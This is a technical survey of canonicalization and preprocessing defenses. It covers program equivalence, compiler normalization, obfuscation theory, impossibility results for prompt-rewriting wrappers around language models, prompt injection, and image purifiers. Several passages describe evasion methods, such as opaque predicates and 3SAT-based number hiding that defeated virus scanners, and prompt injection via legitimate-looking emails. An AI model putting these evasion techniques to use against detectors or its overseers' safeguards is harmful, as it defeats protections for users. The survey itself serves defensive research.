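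A canonicalizer that only has to handle programs that always stop could run each one on ten fixed inputs and return the ten results. It would return the same results for equivalent programs, but also for a harmless program and one that differs from it only by misbehaving on another input. Barak and colleagues prove that, in one sense, reading the code can't improve on running it. If software can answer a yes-or-no question about behavior for some class of programs, then so can software that knows only a program's length and can run it for limited numbers of steps.

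A canonicalizer that preserves behavior must produce infinitely many different texts for programs that do the same thing. Suppose it turned all the programs that compute the cost of an order into a finite number of texts. A tester could then list those texts and check whether any new program computes the cost of an order by canonicalizing it and looking for the result in the list. Rice's theorem rules out any such check. The same argument works for every behavior. Limiting the length of programs makes the number of texts finite, but it can still be enormous. A designer who finds two equivalent programs that the canonicalizer turns into different texts can always add a rule that merges them, so every canonicalizer of this kind can be improved.

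### The defender's smaller problem

The robustness proof for normalize-and-predict requires two programs to share a normal form only if the attacker's changes can turn one into the other. Bubble sort and merge sort both sort a list, but no sequence of renamings and line swaps turns one into the other, so a canonicalizer that defends against those changes can give them different normal forms.

Equivalence of this narrower kind can be decidable even in a language that can express any computation. *Elementary recursive algorithms* (2021) studies recursive programs. Whether two such programs behave the same is undecidable once they have a few basic operations on whole numbers. The paper defines reductions that rearrange a program without changing the algorithm it expresses. Under these reductions, every program has a canonical form that is unique apart from trivial differences.

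If a program can decide whether any two texts are equivalent, then a canonicalizer for that equivalence exists. It goes through all possible texts from shortest to longest, taking texts of equal length in dictionary order, and returns the first one equivalent to the input. It always stops, because it reaches the input itself if no earlier text matches. Fortnow and Grochow (2009), in *Complexity Classes of Equivalence Problems Revisited*, call the result the first canonical form. This search is far too slow in practice, since there are about 10^198 texts of 100 printable characters.

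Even a short list of allowed changes can make it undecidable whether two inputs are equivalent, as happens with some of the equations on which Knuth-Bendix completion runs forever. Equivalence becomes decidable if the attacker can't exceed a given length at any step, because each set of inputs connected by these changes is then finite and a search can, in principle, cover it.

The list also has to match the changes the attacker can make. A person or a language model can rewrite a function using a different algorithm, and a list of 35 or 42 mechanical changes doesn't cover that. The more freely the attacker can rewrite code, the closer the defender's problem comes to general program equivalence, which is undecidable.

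### What the decidable cases cost

Consistent renaming requires the least computation to handle, because numbering the local variables takes only one pass through the program. Finding every pair of matching fragments inside a large program is harder, because `x + 1` can mean different things in two places. *Hashing Modulo Alpha-Equivalence* (2021) presents an algorithm that gives fragments the same hash when they differ only in the names of their internal variables, in time proportional to n log² n for a program of size n. Blaauwbroek, Olšák and Geuvers (2024), in *Hashing Modulo Context-Sensitive α-Equivalence*, reduce this to n log n and also take into account where each fragment's outside variables come from. For a program with a million parts, log n is about 20.

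A hash is enough for comparing programs, but a model needs something it can read. Fortnow and Grochow distinguish a complete invariant, which is any output that two inputs share exactly when they are equivalent, from a canonical form, which must also be equivalent to the input. They prove that if every equivalence with a fast complete invariant also had a fast canonical form, a fast randomized algorithm could factor whole numbers, which would break RSA encryption. ("Fast" here means in polynomial time.)

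The proof treats two numbers as equivalent if their squares leave the same remainder when divided by N, the number to be factored. That remainder is a complete invariant and is easy to compute. For N = 15 and x = 2, the equivalent numbers are 2, 7, 8 and 13, because their squares all leave remainder 4. Suppose the canonical form of this group is 7. Since 2² and 7² leave the same remainder, 15 divides (7 − 2)(7 + 2) = 45, and the greatest common divisor of 7 − 2 and 15 is 5, a factor of 15. This way of factoring N fails if the canonical form is x or N − x, but that happens at most half the time when x is chosen at random.

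Equivalence is decidable for loop-free code over fixed-width integers because such code has finitely many inputs. For example, `x + y` and `(x & y) + (x | y)` always give the same sum. Checking this for every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 2^64 tests, or about 585 years at a billion tests per second. Software can instead translate the question into a logical formula and use a solver to search for an input on which the results differ. Solvers often succeed quickly, but no known method is always fast. Even for plain logical formulas, equivalence is coNP-complete, as Fortnow and Grochow note, so a method that was always fast would prove P = NP.

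Regular expressions, which describe patterns in text, have a normal form. `(a|b)*` and `(a*b*)*` both match every string of a's and b's. Software can convert any regular expression into an automaton, a machine that reads a string one letter at a time and moves between states. The smallest automaton for a pattern is unique except for the names of its states, and numbering the states in a fixed search order fixes those names. But the automaton can be exponentially larger than the expression. Matching strings whose 20th letter from the end is an a requires 2^20 states, about a million. Deciding whether two regular expressions match the same strings is PSPACE-complete.

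Kleene algebra with tests extends this algebra to programs. It treats each action and test as a letter of unknown meaning, and has laws for sequence, choice and repetition. If p is an action and b is a test, `while b: p` becomes (b p)* b̄, where b̄ means that b is false. The laws are enough to prove that unrolling a loop once changes nothing, but not that adding 1 to a variable and then subtracting 1 restores it. Deciding whether two programs are equal under these laws is also PSPACE-complete.

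*Making Relational Hoare Logic Alignment Complete* (2022) uses the algebra to prove that every program in a simple language is equivalent to a single loop with an extra variable that records which step comes next. The paper calls this loop a normal form, but it standardizes only the program's shape. A step that does nothing still adds a branch to the loop, so two equivalent programs can have different normal forms.

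Equivalence is decidable in the simply typed lambda calculus, a small language in which programs build and apply functions. Its reduction rules terminate and are confluent, so comparing normal forms decides equivalence. But normal forms can be huge. Let `two` be the function that takes f and returns a function that applies f twice. Then `two(two)(two)(two)` reduces to a function that applies f 65,536 times, and adding one more `(two)` increases the number of applications to 2^65536. Richard Statman proved in the 1970s that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to decide equivalence in this language.

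### What compilers do instead

Compilers normalize real programs every day, at acceptable cost, by aiming for less. Most start by converting code to static single assignment form, or SSA, in which the program assigns each variable exactly once. Here a programmer has used one variable for two values:

```python
total = price * quantity
total = total + 5
return total
```

In SSA this becomes:

```python
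total1 = price * quantity
total2 = total1 + 5
return total2
```

A version that used two names from the start would look the same after renaming. Where two branches meet, SSA adds an operation that selects the value from whichever branch ran. According to *E-Path* (2026), SSA combined with a control-flow graph, a map of the possible jumps between blocks of code, is the standard internal form in optimizing compilers.

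The compiler then runs a series of passes, each of which rewrites the program. MLIR's canonicalizing pass, for instance, moves constants to the right, so that 4 + x becomes x + 4, and removes operations whose results nothing uses. Developers add and remove rules over time, so a defense that uses a model trained on one set of normal forms may need to retrain it when the rules change. LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, has a pass that resembles the toy canonicalizer more closely. Fargnoli (2024), in *Add IRNormalizer Pass*, describes it as reordering and renaming instructions so that developers can compare two versions of a program after different optimizations.

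The order of passes matters, because each one overwrites the program it receives. Suppose one pass rewrites `x * 2` as `x << 1`, which shifts the binary digits of x one place to the left, and another rewrites `(x * 2) // 2` as `x`. An attacker can submit any of three equivalent expressions:

| Expression submitted | Shift pass, then cancel pass | Cancel pass, then shift pass |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | `a` | `a` |
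| `(a * 2) // 2` | `(a << 1) // 2` | `a` |
| `(a << 1) // 2` | `(a << 1) // 2` | `(a << 1) // 2` |

Compiler writers call this the phase-ordering problem. It is usually a problem of speed. *nncase* (2025), which presents a compiler for language models, gives an example in which applying one rule too early leaves an unnecessary rearrangement of data in the final program. Using a fixed order doesn't solve the problem for a canonicalizer, because both orders in the table leave the attacker a choice of two outputs.

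Equality saturation stores many versions of a program without overwriting any of them. It keeps them in an e-graph, a structure that groups equivalent expressions into e-classes. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (2026) explains that each entry in an e-class is an operation whose arguments are e-classes, so a small graph can represent many expressions.

For `(a << 1) // 2`, the e-graph starts with one class for each part of the expression. A rule that `x << 1` equals `x * 2` adds `a * 2` to the class that contains `a << 1`. The cancel rule then matches and merges the class of the whole expression with the class of `a`. As *e-boost* (2025) describes, the software keeps applying rules until they add nothing new or it reaches a resource limit, then extracts the best expression according to a cost function. All three expressions in the table come out as `a`.

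This could produce exact normal forms if every rule also worked in reverse and the process always finished. The e-graphs of two equivalent inputs would then represent the same expressions, and an exact search for the best-scoring one, with a fixed rule for ties, would return the same result for both. But reversed rules often prevent the process from finishing. The reversed cancel rule turns `a` into `(a * 2) // 2`, then applies to `a * 2`, and so on forever. Even when the process can finish, the e-graph may be too large. If the rules allow a sum to be reordered and regrouped in any way, the e-graph needs a class for every nonempty subset of the sum's terms, which is 1,048,575 classes for 20 terms. Sorting the terms gives a normal form with far less work. Finding the best-scoring expression can also be hard, and nncase formulates it as an optimization problem for a logic solver.

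Loops are also hard to canonicalize. *E-Path* notes that e-graphs don't extend naturally to general control flow unless something else normalizes it first. Suppose a loop has two counters, i and j, that both start at 0 and increase by 1 each round. To prove that they stay equal, a tool has to assume they are equal at the start of a round and check that they are still equal at the end. Ordinary equality saturation merges only what it has already proved equal, so it keeps both counters, and an attacker could add more. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2025) presents a prototype that can make such assumptions and merge duplicate loop variables.

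Optimized code isn't canonical, because compilers are designed to produce fast code, not to choose consistently between equally fast programs. They also miss optimizations. *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?* (2026) counts an opportunity as missed when a change to a program preserves its output on all valid inputs and makes the compiled version significantly faster. In every such case, the compiler has turned two programs that agree on all valid inputs into different code. Giving the compiler more information doesn't reliably help. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) cites work by Theodoridis and colleagues in which more precise input made a compiler's output worse because its optimizations interacted in unexpected ways.

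### Branches that analysis cannot settle

An attacker who knows that a canonicalizer removes dead code can write dead code that is hard to recognize. An opaque predicate is a branch condition whose outcome its author knows but which software has difficulty determining without running the program. Here is a small one:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    a, b = random_bit(), random_bit()
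    subtotal = price * quantity
    if (a or b) and (a or not b) and (not a or b) and (not a or not b):
        log("security team approved this function")
    return subtotal + 5
```

Each of the four possible values of a and b makes one of the bracketed conditions false, so the `log` line never runs. The branch is a carrier that survives a canonicalizer that deletes comments and renames variables. To remove it safely, the canonicalizer has to prove that the condition is always false. That takes four checks here, and the number doubles with each added variable.

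In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, Moser, Kruegel and Kirda turned this into a general method for hiding numbers in a program. They use 3SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values to variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". Their code sets a result to 1, assigns random values to the variables, and changes the result to 0 if any condition fails. They choose a list that no assignment satisfies, so the result is always 0. An analyzer that could always determine the result without running the code could also solve 3SAT.

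A defender might run the code on a few random values, see 0 every time and assume that the output is always 0. Moser and colleagues counter this by occasionally using a list of conditions that can be satisfied and having an earlier part of the program supply the values that satisfy it. They then use the hidden numbers as jump targets and memory addresses, so that an analyzer can't easily tell which code runs next or which data it uses.

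The researchers tested the method on three worms of the early 2000s. After the changes, two of four commercial virus scanners missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. A research detector that looked for a pattern of behavior recognized all three originals but missed every altered version. That detector depended on a disassembler that could no longer follow the program's jumps, and the researchers report that a simpler way of hiding numbers was enough against detectors of the time, so these results don't show that 3SAT defeated the detectors. Programs altered in the simpler way grew by 237% on average, while large 3SAT lists sometimes made the code 30 times as big.

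NP-completeness also describes the worst case. Modern solvers can solve a typical list of 200 conditions almost instantly, once a tool has extracted it from the code. *LOOP*, a tool for detecting opaque predicates, records a run of a program, translates the conditions along the way into formulas and uses a solver to check whether they could come out differently. Bardin (2017) reports an automatic analysis of two heavily protected samples of XTunnel, malware from the hack of the US Democratic National Committee. The analysis identified about half of the code as spurious in under three hours.

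A canonicalizer can include such a solver, but it needs a limit on the solver's work, and an attacker who knows the limit can write a condition that exceeds it. The limit should count steps rather than seconds so that the output doesn't depend on how busy the computer is. The canonicalizer could also reject any program with an unsettled branch, but Moser and colleagues warn that treating obfuscated code as malicious causes false alarms, because companies use obfuscation to protect their own software. They recommend running suspicious programs and watching what they do, which defeats most of these tricks. That can detect malware as it acts, but it can't justify deleting a branch that didn't run, because the branch may run only on a particular date.

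### A circuit canonicalizer is an obfuscator

Cryptographers have studied the same problem with the opposite aim. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Obfuscation theory usually deals with circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of inputs and no loops. Circuit equivalence is decidable because software can try every combination of input values.

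Barak and colleagues define an indistinguishability obfuscator O by comparing two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size that compute the same function. No fast algorithm A may be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart, except with a negligible advantage α that shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as the size k grows:

```
| Pr[A(O(C1)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C2)) = 1] | ≤ α(k)
```

They prove that such obfuscators exist if running time doesn't matter. Let O(C) be the first circuit in dictionary order that has the same size as C and computes the same function. Equivalent circuits of the same size then have identical obfuscations, so the difference is zero. This obfuscator is an exact canonicalizer. A defender can cover circuits of different sizes by padding them to a common size with gates that do nothing.

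A fast exact canonicalizer for circuits exists if and only if P = NP. One could use it to find out whether any input makes a circuit output 1, which is an NP-complete problem, by comparing the circuit's canonical form with that of a circuit of the same size that always outputs 0. Conversely, if P = NP, circuit equivalence is easy to decide, and Fortnow and Grochow explain that every easily decided equivalence would then have a fast canonical form.

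Indistinguishability obfuscation requires less, because the two outputs may differ as long as no fast algorithm can tell which circuit each came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed a polynomial-time obfuscator that is secure if several mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) lists digital signatures, public-key encryption and computing on encrypted data among the uses of such obfuscators.

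In principle, an indistinguishability obfuscator O could also serve as a defense. A language model is a fast algorithm, so if it received O(C) in place of a circuit C, its answers would have nearly the same probabilities for every equivalent circuit of the same size. This would cover renaming, opaque predicates and complete rewrites, with no list of changes to maintain.

But the model would have to work from the obfuscated code. Barak and colleagues prove that a fast indistinguishability obfuscator, O, hides the differences between programs about as well as any other obfuscator could. Let O′ be another obfuscator whose output size depends only on the size of its input. O′(C) computes the same function as the program C, so if C is padded to the size of O′(C) and O is applied to both, no fast algorithm can tell the results apart. Anyone who could tell two programs apart by reading O's output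 could therefore also do so from the output of O′, by applying O to it first. So if any such O′ can hide the difference between a safe program and one with a backdoor from a reviewer, O hides it too.

O does not hide everything. Barak and colleagues' main result is that no obfuscator can, because a reader can recover the source code of some specially constructed programs from any equivalent version. The comparison also means little if P = NP, since rival obfuscators could then hide very little. Even so, the dictionary-first circuit would be a poor input for a language model. It has no names, comments or functions, and it is chosen by dictionary order, regardless of clarity. The line `price * quantity` in `order_total` would become a list of gates, and the schoolbook method of multiplying two 32-bit numbers uses 1,024 AND gates to form the partial products, before adding them.

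## Proofs about continuity and lost information

Images and ordinary language have no exact notion of equivalence, unlike programs, whose equivalence is well defined even where nobody can compute it. A designer could treat two images as equivalent if no pixel differs by more than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a difference nobody can see. An attacker allowed to repeat such changes could then turn any image into any other of the same size in at most 255 changes. All images of that size would lie in one component, and an exact canonicalizer would return the same picture for all of them.

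Rounding avoids this by drawing boundaries. If a canonicalizer rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 10, then 51 and 54 both become 50. But 54 and 56 become 50 and 60, so a difference of 2 grows to 10. Proofs about images and language are therefore mostly about whether nearly identical inputs get nearly identical treatment (continuity) and what information the rewriting discards.

### The Defense Trilemma

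Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which are functions D that rewrite a prompt before a language model reads it. A score f(x) measures how badly the model behaves on prompt x. Prompts that score below a threshold τ are safe, and those that score above it are unsafe. A designer might want D to have three properties:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
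- It preserves utility: D(x) = x for every safe prompt x.
- It is complete: f(D(x)) < τ for every prompt x.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no wrapper has all three if f is continuous, safe and unsafe prompts both exist, and the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it doesn't fall into two separate pieces. (The space must also satisfy a mild technical condition, which all familiar geometric spaces meet.)

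In the simplest case, the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each number is its own score, and τ = 0.5. D has to leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. By continuity, D(0.5) = 0.5, so the output's score is not below the threshold.

The general proof works the same way. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged and, because it is continuous, also leaves every limit of safe prompts unchanged. The safe region is open, meaning that any prompt close enough to a safe prompt is also safe. In a connected space, an open region that contains all its limits is either empty or the whole space, so the safe region can't contain all of its limits. Some prompt z outside the safe region is therefore a limit of safe prompts. Its score is exactly τ, since a limit of scores below τ can't be above τ. D leaves z unchanged, so D is not complete.

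Bhatt and colleagues checked their theory with the proof assistant Lean, so the conclusions follow from the assumptions. However, this theorem guarantees a failure only at the threshold. They acknowledge that such a failure is harmless if the model's behavior there is benign. For example, on the line, the wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and never produces a score above 0.5.

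A defender willing to alter a few safe prompts can do better still. The wrapper D(x) = min(x, 0.4) is continuous and complete, and among safe prompts it changes only those scoring between 0.4 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the impossibility result still holds if D may reword safe prompts but must leave their scores unchanged. If D may change those scores by up to ε, they prove only that some output scores at least τ − ε, which can be a safe score.

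The failure can be more serious in higher dimensions. Suppose the prompts fill a plane and the unsafe ones form a disk surrounded by safe ones. By a standard theorem of topology, no continuous function can move every point of a disk to the rim or beyond while leaving the rim in place. So some prompt in the disk stays strictly unsafe.

Bhatt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from slopes. Suppose D stretches distances by at most a factor K, and let ℓ be the most that D changes a prompt's score per unit of distance it moves the prompt. Since D leaves z where it is, it can move a prompt x by at most (K + 1) times the distance from x to z. The prompt therefore stays unsafe if

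```
f(x) > τ + ℓ · (K + 1) · dist(x, z)
```

For example, with K = 1 and ℓ = 1, a prompt at distance 0.1 from z stays unsafe if its score exceeds τ + 0.2. Such prompts exist only if the score rises steeply toward the unsafe region but changes slowly in the directions D moves prompts.

To test this, the researchers scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses on a grid of how indirect a request was and how much it appealed to authority. They filled 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. They then simulated a smooth wrapper that moved prompts at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which the score fell fastest, so it hardly improved them. The formula predicted that three cells would stay unsafe. Those three did, along with 65 others, which confirms the formula, but only for a wrapper that no defender would choose. The researchers also simulated wrappers that could make a prompt jump to another cell within a set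 number of steps. The theorem doesn't apply to these wrappers because they are discontinuous. With one step allowed, 55 cells stayed unsafe, and with eight steps none did.

### What completeness costs a canonicalizer

A text canonicalizer usually makes such jumps, since a small edit can reorder several lines. It also rewrites most safe inputs. The main theorem therefore doesn't rule out a complete canonicalizer.

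Bhatt and colleagues prove a version for finite sets of prompts that doesn't require continuity. Suppose a wrapper D is complete and leaves safe prompts unchanged. For any unsafe prompt u, D(u) is then a safe prompt s. Since D(s) = s, D maps both u and s to s, so it must merge distinct inputs. A wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and never merges inputs leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe.

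A counting argument extends this result to canonicalizers that alter safe prompts. If a canonicalizer D maps a finite set of texts into itself and never maps two texts to the same output, its outputs include every text in the set, including the unsafe ones. A defense can avoid this without merging inputs by producing texts outside the set, for example by wrapping untrusted text in special markers or encoding it. Experiments are then needed to test whether the model behaves safely on the marked or encoded text.

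A canonicalizer D is designed to merge inputs, and this reduces accuracy only when the merged inputs have different correct answers. Bhatt and colleagues also point out that D's output doesn't show whether the original input was an attack, so any software that logs or detects attacks has to read the input before D runs.

Canonicalizers are rarely complete, because one that preserves meaning also preserves planted instructions. To remove those instructions, a canonicalizer would have to merge texts that mean different things.

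### Whether prompts form a connected space

A prompt is a string of characters, and there is nothing halfway between two neighboring strings. If every string counts as a separate point, the space of prompts is not connected and the theorem doesn't apply. Bhatt and colleagues themselves give a counterexample that has all three properties: one safe prompt, one unsafe prompt and a wrapper that turns both into the safe one.

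They respond that any finite table of scored prompts can be extended to a continuous score on a connected space, where the theorem holds. But the point where the wrapper fails may then not correspond to any prompt that someone could type. For example, a safe prompt with score 0.2 can sit at position 0 and an unsafe prompt with score 0.8 at position 1, joined by the line f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x. The wrapper defined by D(x) = x for x ≤ 0.5 and D(x) = 1 − x for x > 0.5 is continuous, leaves all the safe points unchanged and sends the unsafe prompt to the safe one. It fails only at x = 0.5, where there is no prompt.

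The grid experiment leaves the same doubt. According to the theorem, some prompt should score exactly τ (0.5 in this experiment), but the closest boundary cell was 0.375 away from τ. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarse grid and expect it to vanish on a finer one. It would if the score were continuous, but replacing "always" with "never" can reverse a model's response, and no smaller edits lead from one word to the other.

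Language models convert words into vectors in a connected space, but an attacker who can send only text can reach only the vectors that real words produce. The assumption of a connected space suits images better, because pixel values change in fine steps.

Few published papers respond to the theorem. *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs* (2026) accepts it and adds a complementary bound on how large the vulnerable region can become. Other impossibility arguments have different starting points. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) attributes the problem to the model and argues that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented as long as instructions and data share one representation space with no enforced separation.

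*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the argument that is hardest for a canonicalizer to get around, because it doesn't depend on geometry. It uses contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the norms of the context determine whether a flow of information is acceptable. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate, and that a defender who tightens the norms will block legitimate flows. For instance, an honest sender and a thief could write exactly the same email, saying that a company's auditors have moved and that invoices should go to a new address. Because the words are identical, no way of rewriting them can separate the two cases.

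### Near-ties in a standard order

Canonicalizers often can't be continuous. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, study data with symmetries, such as a list of points in space whose order carries no meaning. They address accuracy and reliability rather than attacks, but their results apply to any canonicalizer for such data.

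Sorting a list of plain numbers is continuous. If 3.00 in the list (3.00, 3.01) rises to 3.02, the sorted list becomes (3.01, 3.02), and neither entry has moved by more than 0.01. Points in a plane behave differently. Suppose the canonicalizer sorts them by their first coordinate:

| Points submitted | Standard order |
|---|---|
| A = (1.00, 9), B = (1.01, 2) | (1.00, 9), (1.01, 2) |
| A = (1.02, 9), B = (1.01, 2) | (1.01, 2), (1.02, 9) |

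Point A moved by 0.02. In the output, the first point's second coordinate fell from 9 to 2 and the second point's rose from 2 to 9. The output as a whole moved by about 9.9, or 495 times as far as the input.

The toy canonicalizer for code has a similar weakness. It turns `a = 19; b = 20; return a - b` into `v0 = 19; v1 = 20; return v0 - v1`. If an attacker changes 19 to 21, the canonicalizer swaps the two assignments and outputs `v0 = 20; v1 = 21; return v1 - v0`, so one edit changes all three lines. The robustness proof doesn't cover this edit because it also changes what the program does.

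Any rule for putting unordered points in a plane into a standard order must have jumps. To see why, suppose a continuous rule existed, and take two points, A on the left and B on the right, with A listed first. Let them trade places by moving along a circle around their midpoint. They never come close to each other, so a continuous rule can't switch their order along the way, and A is still first at the end. But A is now on the right, and the two occupied positions are the same as at the start. The rule has given the same unordered pair two different orders, so it is not a canonicalizer. The argument fails on a line, because two points can't trade places there without meeting.

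Dym and colleagues credit earlier researchers with the result for reordering and prove a similar one for rotations. Every rule for standardizing the orientation of two or more points in a plane has a jump, where a small change in the input causes a large change in the output. For example, one natural rule turns a drawing about its center until the first point lies directly to the right. If that point is at (0.01, 0) and another is at (5, 0), the drawing stays as it is. If the first point shifts to (−0.01, 0), the drawing turns by 180 degrees and the other point lands at (−5, 0).

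An attacker who can make changes outside the list of equivalences may be able to exploit these jumps. The canonicalizer cancels any reordering exactly, but an attacker who finds a near-tie and slightly changes one value can give the model a very different input. The attack works only if the model then answers differently, and a model trained on normal forms may handle both versions well.

In Dym and colleagues' own test, sorting helped far more than it hurt. They turned images of handwritten digits into lists of 100 points in random order and trained a small network to recognize them. The network got 25.5% right without a standard order and 85.6% right when a program sorted the points by horizontal position. A continuous alternative to sorting reached 88.7%. The test measured ordinary accuracy, with no attacker looking for near-ties.

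The continuous alternative, a weighted frame, averages the model's answers over several orders. Each order comes from sorting the points along a different direction, and in one version its weight depends on the smallest gap between any two points in that direction. When two points are about to change places, the weight is close to zero, so the swap barely affects the average. For 100 distinct points in a plane, at most 198 orders are needed, while an average with equal weights would need all 100!. Running a large model 198 times for each input would still take a lot of compute. Dym and colleagues used random samples instead, and with a single sample, accuracy fell to about 75%, below that of plain sorting.

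### Ignoring too much

A defense can also fail by treating inputs that need different answers as the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an input altered so that its correct label changes but the model's output does not. In an ordinary adversarial example, the correct label stays the same and the model's output changes.

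To find such inputs, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backward. It converts an image into a long list of numbers and scores 1,000 kinds of object using only the first 1,000 numbers. The researchers combined the first 1,000 numbers from one image with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, but the classifier gave them exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was similar to that of standard networks of the time, so those tests had not revealed the problem. A gradient-guided search found the same weakness in a conventional network.

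This failure can coexist with a correct proof of robustness. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%. This means that the classifier labeled 87% of the test images correctly and provably would keep giving those labels if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers made changes within that limit and asked 40 people what digits they saw. On 100 images altered by a program, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof assumed that changes of up to 0.4 never turn one digit into another.

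Choosing a smaller limit doesn't solve the problem, because distance between images is a poor measure of meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, and another copy in which random noise changes the photograph by the same total amount. A model that keeps the same label under all changes of that size will label the pineapple a goldfinch, but a model that doesn't may mislabel the noisy copy. They prove that it is as hard to construct a distance that always puts images with the same label closer together than images with different labels as it is to construct a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, software could label any image by finding the nearest of a few labeled examples.

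The same difficulty applies to a perfect canonicalizer for images or language. If it merged two inputs exactly when they had the same correct answer, it would already have solved the task, because a lookup table could then map each normal form to its answer. A practical canonicalizer has to use a cruder definition of equivalence, which will separate some inputs with the same answer or merge some with different answers.

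An attacker can exploit the second kind of error without changing the model. Suppose a canonicalizer removes all formatting from contracts, including strikethrough, and an attacker strikes out the clause that lets a buyer cancel. A person sees that the clause no longer applies, but the model receives the same text as before and still answers that the buyer may cancel.

### Adding randomness

A defender who can't define equivalence might change the input at random to try to disrupt the attack. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) shows why this tends to be self-defeating. Let t be the random transformation and F the model. The defender wants F(t(x)) = F(x), so that the randomness doesn't change the model's answers to ordinary inputs. If this held for every input and every random choice, the defended model would make the same mistakes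 as the original, including on the attacker's inputs.

They work through an example with one number as the input. Inputs from two equally common classes follow bell curves with standard deviation 1, centered on −1 and +1, and the model answers according to the sign. The attacker can shift the input by ε. The defense adds random noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. At first the model isn't used to the noise. The defender then retrains it, which moves its cutoff from 0 to 1, and finally has it take a majority vote over many noisy copies. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, Gao and colleagues' formulas give these results:

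| Model | Correct without attack | Correct under attack, of those correct before | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

The middle column shows the measure that Gao and colleagues use. By that measure, noise helps at first, but the benefit shrinks as the defender recovers ordinary accuracy, and the vote removes it completely. They prove that this trade-off always holds in their setting, and their attacks on image classifiers follow the same pattern. Measured over all inputs, noise never helps in this example. It raises the middle column only because it makes the model get many of the vulnerable inputs wrong before any attack.

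The Defense Trilemma also covers randomized wrappers. Bhatt and colleagues apply the theorem to a random wrapper's average score. If that average varies continuously and matches f on safe prompts, it equals τ at some boundary prompt. Some rewrites of that prompt then score above τ, unless they all score exactly τ.

If an attacker adds δ to an input x and the defense adds random noise θ, the model receives x + δ + θ, which still contains all of δ. A canonicalizer that treats x and x + δ as equivalent removes δ. Gao and colleagues still consider random preprocessing useful against attackers who know little about the defense or can make only a few queries, because it makes the model's responses a less reliable guide for the attackers' search.

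## Experiments with purified images

Most image defenses are purifiers. Many did well against the attacks their designers tested but have since failed against better ones.

Most of these tests use three collections of labeled images. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 32-pixel-wide photographs of ten kinds of object, and ImageNet contains larger photographs of 1,000 kinds. There is usually a fixed limit on how much the attacker can change an image. A limit of 8/255, for example, means that no color value may change by more than 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice.

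### Compression, smoothing and early generative models

A typical attack adds a faint pattern to an image, and early defenses used ordinary image processing to erase it. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks, represents each block as a sum of waves, and rounds the strength of each wave. The rounding removes fine detail and may remove the attack too. Bit-depth reduction rounds the color values themselves, for example from 256 levels to 8.

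Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi introduced in 2017, detects attacks by classifying an image before and after rounding and smoothing it, and rejects the image if the two results differ too much. In its designers' tests, it caught most attacks that weren't adapted to the defense and raised few false alarms. Later that year, Warren He and colleagues defeated it by searching for altered images that the model misclassified both before and after processing.

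Guo and colleagues tried five transformations on ImageNet: cropping with rescaling, bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, and two new ones, total variance minimization and image quilting. Total variance minimization discards random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as possible. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reports that the strongest of the five kept accuracy above 60% when the attacker could change an image by about 1% of its overall size. Guo's team found no attack that worked when the defender kept the random choices secret.

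PixelDefend uses a generative model, a network trained on typical images, to estimate how likely each value of a pixel is, given the pixels before it. It goes through the image and replaces each value with the most likely one within a set distance. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255, and thought an attack through the whole process would be too difficult.

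Defense-GAN uses a generator that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of a digit. For each input image, Defense-GAN searches for the list that produces the closest picture, then gives that picture to the classifier. Its designers expected the generator to be unable to reproduce an attacker's pattern because it had learned only from clean digits.

### Why a zero gradient is not robustness

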